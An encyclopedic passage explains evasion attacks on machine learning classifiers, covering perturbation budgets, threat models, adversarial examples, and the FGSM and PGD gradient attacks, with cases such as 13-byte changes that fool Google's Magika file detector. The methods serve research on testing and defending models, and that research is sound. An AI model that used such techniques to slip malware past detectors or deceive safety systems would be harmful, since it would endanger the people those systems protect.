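# Evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers: perturbed inputs, obfuscated gradients and deceived sensors

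## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained machine learning model give a wrong answer by changing its input but not the model itself. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a neural network that names the animal in a photograph. Spammers carry out evasion attacks when they misspell telltale words to get past a filter, and so do researchers when they alter the pixels of a picture by amounts too small to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered copy that it mislabels, though a person cannot tell the two apart.

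### Scores, loss and gradient

A computer represents an input x as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels makes a list of 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. A classifier uses this list to compute a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write this as c(x) = argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ, where f(x)ᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to label i, and use c*(x) for the true label.

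A classifier with only two categories needs only one score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Such a detector computes a number g(x) and labels the file legitimate if the number is below zero and malicious otherwise. The label doesn't show how close the decision was. A photograph with scores of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01, but it takes a much smaller perturbation to change that label.

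Many systems that do more than classify inputs still contain a classifier. An object detector draws boxes around parts of an image and assigns a category to each box. Many speech recognisers score the possible letters for each short slice of sound and assemble the text from those scores. Detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers because the attacker has to change the classification in several boxes of different sizes, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

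A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x when the true label is y. Neural networks usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. When that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and when it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average loss over the training data. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

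The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows the attacker which adjustments to make. It is a list as long as the input, with one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening this value slightly will raise the loss, a negative entry means that darkening it will, and the size of the entry gives the rate. For a small change δ the new loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

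Each term in the sum may be tiny, but there are thousands of them, and an attacker who knows the gradient can choose the sign of every δᵢ so that they all add up. With random noise, the terms mostly cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the difference on handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For one small network, deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused an error rate of 0%, and noise of 0.3 caused only 5%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore describe such changes as small but "intentionally worst-case".

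The approximation holds only near x, and how far from x it stays accurate depends on the model. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient of the score is the same everywhere. The PDF detectors of Biggio and colleagues counted keywords in the file. To evade a linear one, the attacker added the keyword with the most helpful weight until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough. Neural networks appeared much more robust in the same experiment because their score was almost flat over wide regions, where the near-zero gradient stalled the search. When the researchers added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files, many more attacks succeeded. The apparent robustness was partly a failure of the search, and later work on defences repeated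 the mistake of treating such failures as robustness.

### The adversarial example and its budget

Athalye and colleagues call an altered image x′ an adversarial example of an image x if it is close to x under some measure of distance and the model's label for it, c(x′), differs from the true label of x, c*(x). The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. Its size depends on the norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number, and researchers mostly use one of three. The table applies each norm to two different changes to a 32-by-32 colour image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

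| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8 levels out of 255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm, though one is a faint haze over the whole picture and the other is a single white dot. A claim that a model withstands "small" perturbations therefore means little unless we know which norm was used.

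The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and this budget lets every value move by up to eight steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to the maximum of 255. Most papers give the budget on a 0-to-1 scale, as 0.031 (Athalye and colleagues give the fraction as 8/256, which also rounds to 0.031).

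None of these norms suits every input. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions and set the budget as the total number of keywords added.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, by the ℓ2 norm, that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Many later attacks instead fix a perturbation budget and look for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The smallest perturbation that works leaves the input only just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight shift of that boundary would restore the original label. An attacker trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to stop there and will use the whole budget. Minimal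 perturbations are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but fixed-budget attacks are a better test of its security.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label t that the attacker chose in advance, so the condition becomes c(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, and on some data their success is more meaningful. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has separate categories for many dog breeds, and Athalye and colleagues remark that labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman may not mean much. For a defender, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because the defense must prevent every wrong label rather than just one. Older security papers use "targeted" to mean an attack on particular inputs or users rather than on any that come along. Biggio and Roli keep that meaning and call an attack "error-specific"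 when the attacker chooses the label.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model gets 95 of 100 test images right and the attack then flips 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%, because the five images it already got wrong also count as errors. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, since a better attack might find one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and the true accuracy can be much lower.

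Accuracy measured at a single budget can also mislead, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget. Their example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the system rejected images that lay too far from its training data. This helped at small budgets but not at larger ones, and it caused some extra errors when nobody was attacking.

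### What falls outside the definition

An evasion attack takes place after the model has been trained. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights and so makes the finished model defective. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden response to some pattern before deployment, then shows the deployed model an input that carries the pattern. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which a model classifies a stop sign with such a pattern as a speed-limit sign. An evasion attack instead exploits weaknesses that the model acquired in ordinary training, though someone who saw only the sign and the wrong label could easily confuse the two.

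In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out its design or weights, and does not need it to make mistakes. The attacker can then practise evasion attacks on a copy of the model. Ordinary errors occur without an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude them from their taxonomy.

Read literally, the two conditions for an adversarial example include an unaltered photograph that the model happens to get wrong, because if x′ equals x, the distance is zero and the label is wrong. Such a photograph is excluded only because the definition also requires somebody to have altered the input on purpose. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues makes this requirement explicit by referring to a "modified" sample. An attacker who tries a hundred untouched photographs and submits the one that the model gets wrong would therefore fall outside the definition, though the system's owner might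 reasonably see no difference.

The opposite difficulty arises when the alteration changes what the input really is. The formula compares the model's answer with c*(x), the true label of the original, so it is valid only if x′ has the same true label. Szegedy and colleagues explicitly assume that imperceptibly tiny changes to an image do not normally change its class. With a larger budget, this assumption can fail. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7", allowing a total change of 5,000 brightness levels, enough to turn about twenty of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. In one run, the result only weakly resembled a 7, and the classifier was plainly wrong. In another, they added the term that draws the image towards real examples of the other class. The result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and it is hard to say which label would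 be correct. If the process had produced a clean 7, "7" would be the correct answer and the image would not be an adversarial example, even if the formula counted it as one.

A small ε is therefore a proxy for the real requirement, that the input's true class stays the same. Security work often has a firmer test, which is whether the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. Malware must still run, for example, and *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) says a spammer will not alter his emails to the point "where they no longer help sell his product".

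### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace research on the subject to that 2004 paper. Spammers had already learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game with costs on both sides. Their filter added up the evidence from each feature of a message, such as a word, and compared the total with a threshold. The spammer looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and made them only if they cost less than he gained by getting the message through.

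The analysis assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005) considered unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and the ability to send test messages. If the attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one a feature at a time, the filter's decision must flip at some point, and the feature changed at that point is one that affects the decision. If the filter is linear and has continuous features, the attacker can estimate its weights with further tests, then change the feature that has the most effect relative to how undesirable the change is to the attacker.

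By 2010, researchers knew that linear filters were weak, and some hoped that nonlinear models would do better. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files when the detector was nonlinear, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. But their strategy was suited to linear detectors. A gradient attack they published with Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear detectors too, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to refute their earlier conclusion.

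Szegedy and colleagues found much the same attack in the same year while trying to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected that changing a network's answer would require visibly changing the object or its background. But they were able to make a leading network of the time label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

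### Four names that answer different questions

The literature now uses several names that describe different aspects of an attack rather than separate kinds. "Evasion" describes the goal and the timing, which is to get a wrong answer from a model already in use. "Perturbed input" describes the means. "Sensor-directed attack" describes where the deception enters, since the attacker sends a false physical signal into the camera, microphone or other sensor that produces the model's input.

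Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for a property of certain defences, not for an attack. The design of these defences leaves the attacker without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. Vassilev and colleagues later used the term more loosely, writing of "the Obfuscated Gradients attack" to mean the techniques that Athalye and colleagues developed to get round such defences.

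All four terms can apply to a single attack. Suppose someone projects a computed pattern of light into a car's camera so that the software misreads a stop sign. This is an evasion attack that deceives a sensor, and the light changes the recorded image by a perturbation δ. If the software also cleans each image with a filter that has no usable gradient, the attacker must get around an obfuscated gradient to compute the pattern. A spammer who pads an email with innocent words only needs to perturb the input.

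## What the attacker knows and can do

A claim that a classifier resists evasion attacks means little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may paint over the whole picture will always succeed. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

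### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. This includes the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged and connected) and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of passes through the data). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. The attacker may be able to send it inputs and read its predictions, as any customer of a cloud service can, but doesn't know how the developer trained it.

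Grey-box attacks cover everything between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, have data similar to the training data, or know which features a malware detector extracts from a file.

The boundary between grey-box and white-box attacks is not firm. Vassilev and colleagues count an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data as grey-box, yet they describe white-box evasion as requiring only the architecture and weights. The looser definition of white-box suits evasion better, because an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an input without the training data.

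Other authors categorize attackers differently. Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has no knowledge of the model but may have some access to its outputs or training data. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for an attacker with partial knowledge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth category, "no-box", for an attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

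### What the defender reveals, item by item

Athalye and colleagues had already complained in 2018 that papers used the same word for slightly different threat models. They declined to redefine the vocabulary yet again and instead listed the things that a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- any randomness the system uses when it classifies an input, where the attacker may know the values drawn or only their distribution
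- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can query the model, and whether the replies contain scores or only the top label

When a defence alters each input at random, it matters whether the attacker knows the random values or only their distribution. Suppose a system shifts every picture sideways by between 0 and 10 pixels before classifying it. An attacker who knows the value drawn has to defeat a single shift, while one who knows only the distribution needs a perturbation that works for most of the eleven possible shifts. This is harder but still feasible, since the attacker can try all eleven offline. Athalye and colleagues give their white-box attacker the distribution but not the values.

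An attacker also learns more from a system that returns scores than from one that returns only labels. If the score for "cat" drops from 0.80 to 0.78 after a small change to the input, the attacker learns that the change helped. When the system returns only the label "cat", the attacker learns nothing until the label changes, so query attacks need different methods for the two situations.

Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing threat model should give the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If an attack succeeds equally often against two defences but takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, the second defence is no more robust.

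### Two cases that the labels fit badly

Suppose a company downloads a public image classifier, fine-tunes it (continues its training) on private photographs, and runs the result on its own server. The architecture and original weights are public, but the final weights and the photographs are secret. An attacker in this case knows more than the grey-box attacker in NIST's example, who knows the architecture but not the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and may change them only a little, so the public model could closely approximate the secret one.

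If a company has fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can use the original as a surrogate, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the company's server. Carlini and colleagues advise people who test defences to choose a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and the public original is the obvious candidate. The attack's success rate will depend on how much fine-tuning changed the model. The company can measure that rate by attacking the original and running the resulting examples through its own version.

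If a phone app classifies pictures without an internet connection, the model's weights must be on the phone. Encryption can delay an attacker from reading them, but the phone has to decrypt them to run the model, and the attacker controls the phone. The attacker can also query the model without limit, and no server records the attempts. If the maker replaces the weights in an update, the attacker's phone receives the new ones too. The training data may stay secret, which makes this a grey-box case on a strict reading of NIST's definition, but for evasion it is sensible to assume white-box access.

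### Which capabilities evasion needs

Knowledge concerns what the attacker can find out, and capability concerns what the attacker can do. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, most of which belong to other attacks:

- Training data control is the power to insert or modify training examples, and attackers use it for poisoning.
- Model control is the power to change the model's weights.
- Testing data control is the power to perturb the inputs that the finished model receives.
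- Label limit is really a restriction. It describes a poisoner who can alter training examples but not their labels.
- Source code control is the power to modify the learning algorithm or the software libraries it uses.
- Query access is the power to submit inputs and receive labels or scores.

Every evasion attack requires control over the testing data. A black-box attacker usually also needs query access to the model, but can do without it by building a surrogate model from independent data. A white-box attacker needs to be able to read the model's weights but not change them.

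Attackers differ in how much control they have over the test data. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without stating it, that the attacker can set the model's input features directly. This is reasonable for someone who uploads an image file, since the features are the pixels. A malware author edits a program, and the detector extracts features from it, so the author may struggle to produce particular feature values while keeping the program working. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has even less control, because distance, lighting and the camera all affect the pixels that reach the model.

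### The argument for a fully informed attacker

Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, even when they expect real ones to know less. Their argument has three premises.

Secrets leak. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle allows small secrets, and they propose two tests for them. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. An encryption key passes both tests. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to the model's outputs fails the second, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Model weights do badly on both tests, because replacing them usually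 means retraining the model, and model extraction can recover information about them through queries.

Attackers sometimes have a deployed model's weights because the developer has published them. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used it to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner, and Google had also published it as open-source software. The researchers guessed that Gmail ran the published version, then sent samples through Gmail (with permission) and saw similar behaviour. The weights were identical. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they could make Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so malware could go to a scanner built for a different type of file.

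The second premise is that an attacker who lacks the weights can use a surrogate. An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training and studying a copy of its model. But a surrogate doesn't fully replace the weights. Nasr and colleagues also designed a defence for Magika that relies on a small set of secrets. Against the defended version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Secrecy therefore helps somewhat, which makes this premise weaker than the first.

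The third premise is that the worst case bounds all the others. Let a(K) be the model's accuracy against the best attack available to someone with knowledge K. If a second attacker knows everything in K and more, with the same goal, budget and access, then

a(more knowledge) ≤ a(K)

because the better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the same attack. A model that keeps 60% accuracy against the best white-box attack will keep at least 60% against every less informed attacker with the same budget. The reverse doesn't hold, so a black-box test cannot establish white-box robustness.

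Measured accuracies can break this inequality because they depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A poorly chosen white-box attack might leave a model with 60% accuracy when a black-box attack reduces it to 40%. If a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, Athalye and colleagues therefore take this as a warning sign that the white-box attack has failed to find a useful gradient.

The worst case also interests people who aren't worried about attackers. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

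### The objection that few attackers know this much

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Organisations generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. The researchers conclude that academic work is often too generous to the attacker, including in the number of queries it allows. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a group from industry and academia who could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. However, Grosse and colleagues found that the assumptions behind all six attacks they studied, including evasion, hold for some systems in practice. They also caution that a survey of permitted access may understate the real exposure.

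Eykholt and colleagues develop the objection using a published attack on a hospital model that detects staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has white-box access to the model and makes extra record requests so that the one illicit request looks normal. The attack's designers defended the assumption of white-box access by arguing that an attacker can infer a model's details through queries. Eykholt and colleagues reply that a nurse has no obvious way to query a security tool run by the IT department. They add that asking for access would look odd, and so would making the many queries that followed.

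The attacker also needs to know what other users have accessed. With the whole access log, the attack hid the illicit request 77% of the time and the extra requests 100%. With partial knowledge, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% of a week's log contains 24,749 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access but could bypass the detector instead.

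Eykholt and colleagues argue that the usual threat model ignores defenders' ability to notice an attack. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing AI security, either filter out adversarial inputs or change the model to handle them. They think simple detection of suspicious queries could stop many existing attacks before they begin, though not in every application. This argument weakens the second premise above, because training a surrogate on the target's outputs takes queries that a defender may notice.

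*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns detectors of malicious network traffic, which run inside an organisation where outsiders cannot query them. The paper calls white-box access to such detectors "highly unrealistic" but grants it anyway, on the grounds that protection which works under harsh conditions will be worth even more under mild ones. That argument holds only if the attacks are strong, however much the attacker knows. The paper used three gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues describe two of them as nearly identical, and the third was never intended as a strong test.

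A better reply is that attackers sometimes have this access, as they did with Magika and do with models on phones. Athalye and colleagues also demand less than the objection implies. Under their minimum requirements, a defender can keep the weights secret, and they tested each defence under the threat model its designers had claimed. They do insist that the attacker be able to query the model, and they don't treat a slow attack as a weaker one. The remaining disagreement is over whether a defender's chance to notice the attacker's preparations should count as part of the defence. It should for the hospital, which can see who queries its detector, but not for the phone, where nobody monitors the queries. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence proposed for security reasons needs a threat model that realistically describes some attacker.

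### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the attacker has to design a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge as knowledge of the whole system, including any defence, so they count adaptive attacks as white-box. An attacker who had the classifier's weights but didn't know about a filter in front of it would not have full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, because resisting them is a bare minimum and doesn't show whether the defence will resist later attacks.

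A researcher can have white-box access, with every weight and every line of code, and still run a standard attack with its default settings instead of an adaptive one. Standard attacks were tuned against earlier defences and may fail against a new one even when a small adjustment would make them work. An attacker can sometimes adapt without the weights, for example by switching to a query-based method after learning that a defence hides its gradients.

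Because no single attack is best on every image, Athalye and colleagues recommend trying several and counting an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack makes the classifier mislabel images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another makes it mislabel images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 30%.

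### The main families of attack

The table lists what each family of attacks typically requires. An attacker who combines families, for instance by using a surrogate model to design a physical object, must meet the requirements of each.

| Family | Knowledge assumed | Access needed | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | Architecture and weights | A copy of the model to compute gradients on, and a way to submit the result | The digital input |
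| Transfer | The task and roughly what the data look like; no weights of the target | A surrogate model and a way to submit the result; some versions also query the target to train the surrogate | The digital input |
| Score query | Little or none about the model's internals | Repeated queries that return scores | The digital input |
| Decision query | Little or none about the model's internals | Repeated queries that return only the top label | The digital input |
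| Attacks on obfuscated gradients | Architecture, weights and the defence, including the distribution of any randomness | A copy of the defended model, and a way to submit the result | The digital input |
| Physical object | Usually the weights or a surrogate, plus the likely distances, angles and lighting | The ability to place or alter an object that the sensor will observe | The object, such as a road sign with stickers or a pair of printed spectacle frames |
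| Sensor-directed | How the sensor converts physical signals into data; often also the model or a surrogate, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label | A position from which a signal can reach the sensor | The signal that the sensor receives, such as light projected into a camera |

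## Attacks that follow the model's gradient

Deliberate changes do far more damage than random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues had measured, and Goodfellow and colleagues explained why in 2014. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is w · x, where w is the list of weights. A perturbation δ changes this score by

w · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ

Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the perturbation δ = ε · sign(w) increases the score the most. It raises every input value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every one with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

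Suppose the input is a 32-by-32 colour image with n = 3,072 values, every weight has size m = 0.01, and ε is 0.031. Each value contributes only 0.00031, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, they shift it by 0.95. If the attacker chooses the signs at random instead, the shift is zero on average, with a standard deviation of εm√n, or about 0.017. An image whose score is 0.5 above the threshold would cross it under the aligned perturbation, but random noise of the same size would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations. The advantage of aligned over random changes is √n, so it grows with the size of the image, from about 55 here to about 518 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

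Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for such attacks to work. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which makes them easier to train. The argument also explains why training on random noise gives little protection. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

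### What linearity leaves unexplained

Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all of their network's mistakes, or all the mistakes that different models share. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption directly. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and the strict form of the argument holds only if an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In the tests, the path between the two crossed many pieces, and it tended to cross more than paths in random directions did.

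That result rules out the strict form of the argument, but a network's output can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and recorded the score of the attacker's chosen label. On both datasets they tested, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The looser argument, that the network is roughly linear along the attacked direction, therefore remains plausible.

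Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of only 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation is the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, but to a person that pattern looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such patterns are real regularities in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, because its sign then helps to predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation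 for each input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. If the dog photographs in a collection had an average brightness of 0.52 and the cat photographs 0.50, with hardly any variation within each group, brightness would predict the animal almost perfectly, though no person would use it. An attacker with ε = 0.031 could then get any cat classified as a dog by brightening the whole picture. Ordinary training leads a network to use whatever lowers the loss, whether that is brightness or the shape of the ears.

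To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They gave each image a different label, chosen at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten categories, the new network got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify real photographs.

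A harder version gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "ship". A network that learned only the visible content would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong, but the network trained on this data still classified 43.7% correctly. A network trained on normal data scored 95.3%.

They also did the reverse and removed the non-robust features. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images) to rebuild the training set so that the new images kept only the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness. This difference in robustness is difficult to explain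 by linearity alone, because only the training data differed.

The feature account is incomplete too. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, so some adversarial examples seem to be mere flaws in a particular model. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that in the version of the experiment with random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the perturbed images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, and points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted theirs from supervised models, which learn from labelled data. The feature account is still compatible with the linearity account, because linearity describes how a network amplifies a faint pattern and non-robust features explain why it learned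 that pattern.

### The fast gradient sign method

The linear argument leads directly to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights of the linear classifier with the gradient of the network's loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label y, and uses backpropagation, as in training, to find the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, moves each pixel value by ε in that direction, and clips the results to the valid brightness range. Entries of 0.3 and 0.0002 both produce a full step of ε, because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately and there is no benefit in changing any value by less than the limit. To aim for a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead and subtracts the step.

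For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the best possible attack within the budget. It raised the error rate of the 3-versus-7 classifier from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With the same budget, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network that classifies all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Even at this budget, people can still read the altered digits, because almost all pixels in these images are black or white. On CIFAR-10 images with rescaled brightness values, a budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

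The method's weakness is that it computes the gradient only once, at the original image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) applied it to ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, and the classifier's error rate stayed between about 63% and 69%. Larger budgets hardly helped, probably because the best direction at the original image was no longer the best 32 levels away.

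### Repeated steps and projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and take another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range. The experiments used steps of one brightness level and took a few more than needed to reach the edge of the budget, with 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

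Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, to avoid trivial confusions between ImageNet's dog breeds. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that this version caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases. They found that iterated attacks use much finer perturbations than the single-step method and leave the image recognisable at perturbation budgets where a single step does not.

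Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. They also began each run from a random point within the budget. An attack under the ℓ∞ norm then has five steps:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the original image.
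2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget by clipping each value to within ε of the original, and to the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

For example, suppose a pixel starts at its original value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If its gradient stays positive, four steps take it through 122, 124 and 126 to 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then reverse the gradient's sign, the next step moves the value back to 126, a correction the single-step method can't make.

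#### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size α and the number of steps have to suit each other. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, values that start at the original can't reach the edge of the budget, and the attack is weaker than the stated ε implies. If the steps are very large, values keep jumping from one edge to the other. On the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Those steps total 0.4, which is enough to move a value from the original to either edge, but a value that starts at the wrong edge has to move 0.6, which takes 60 steps.

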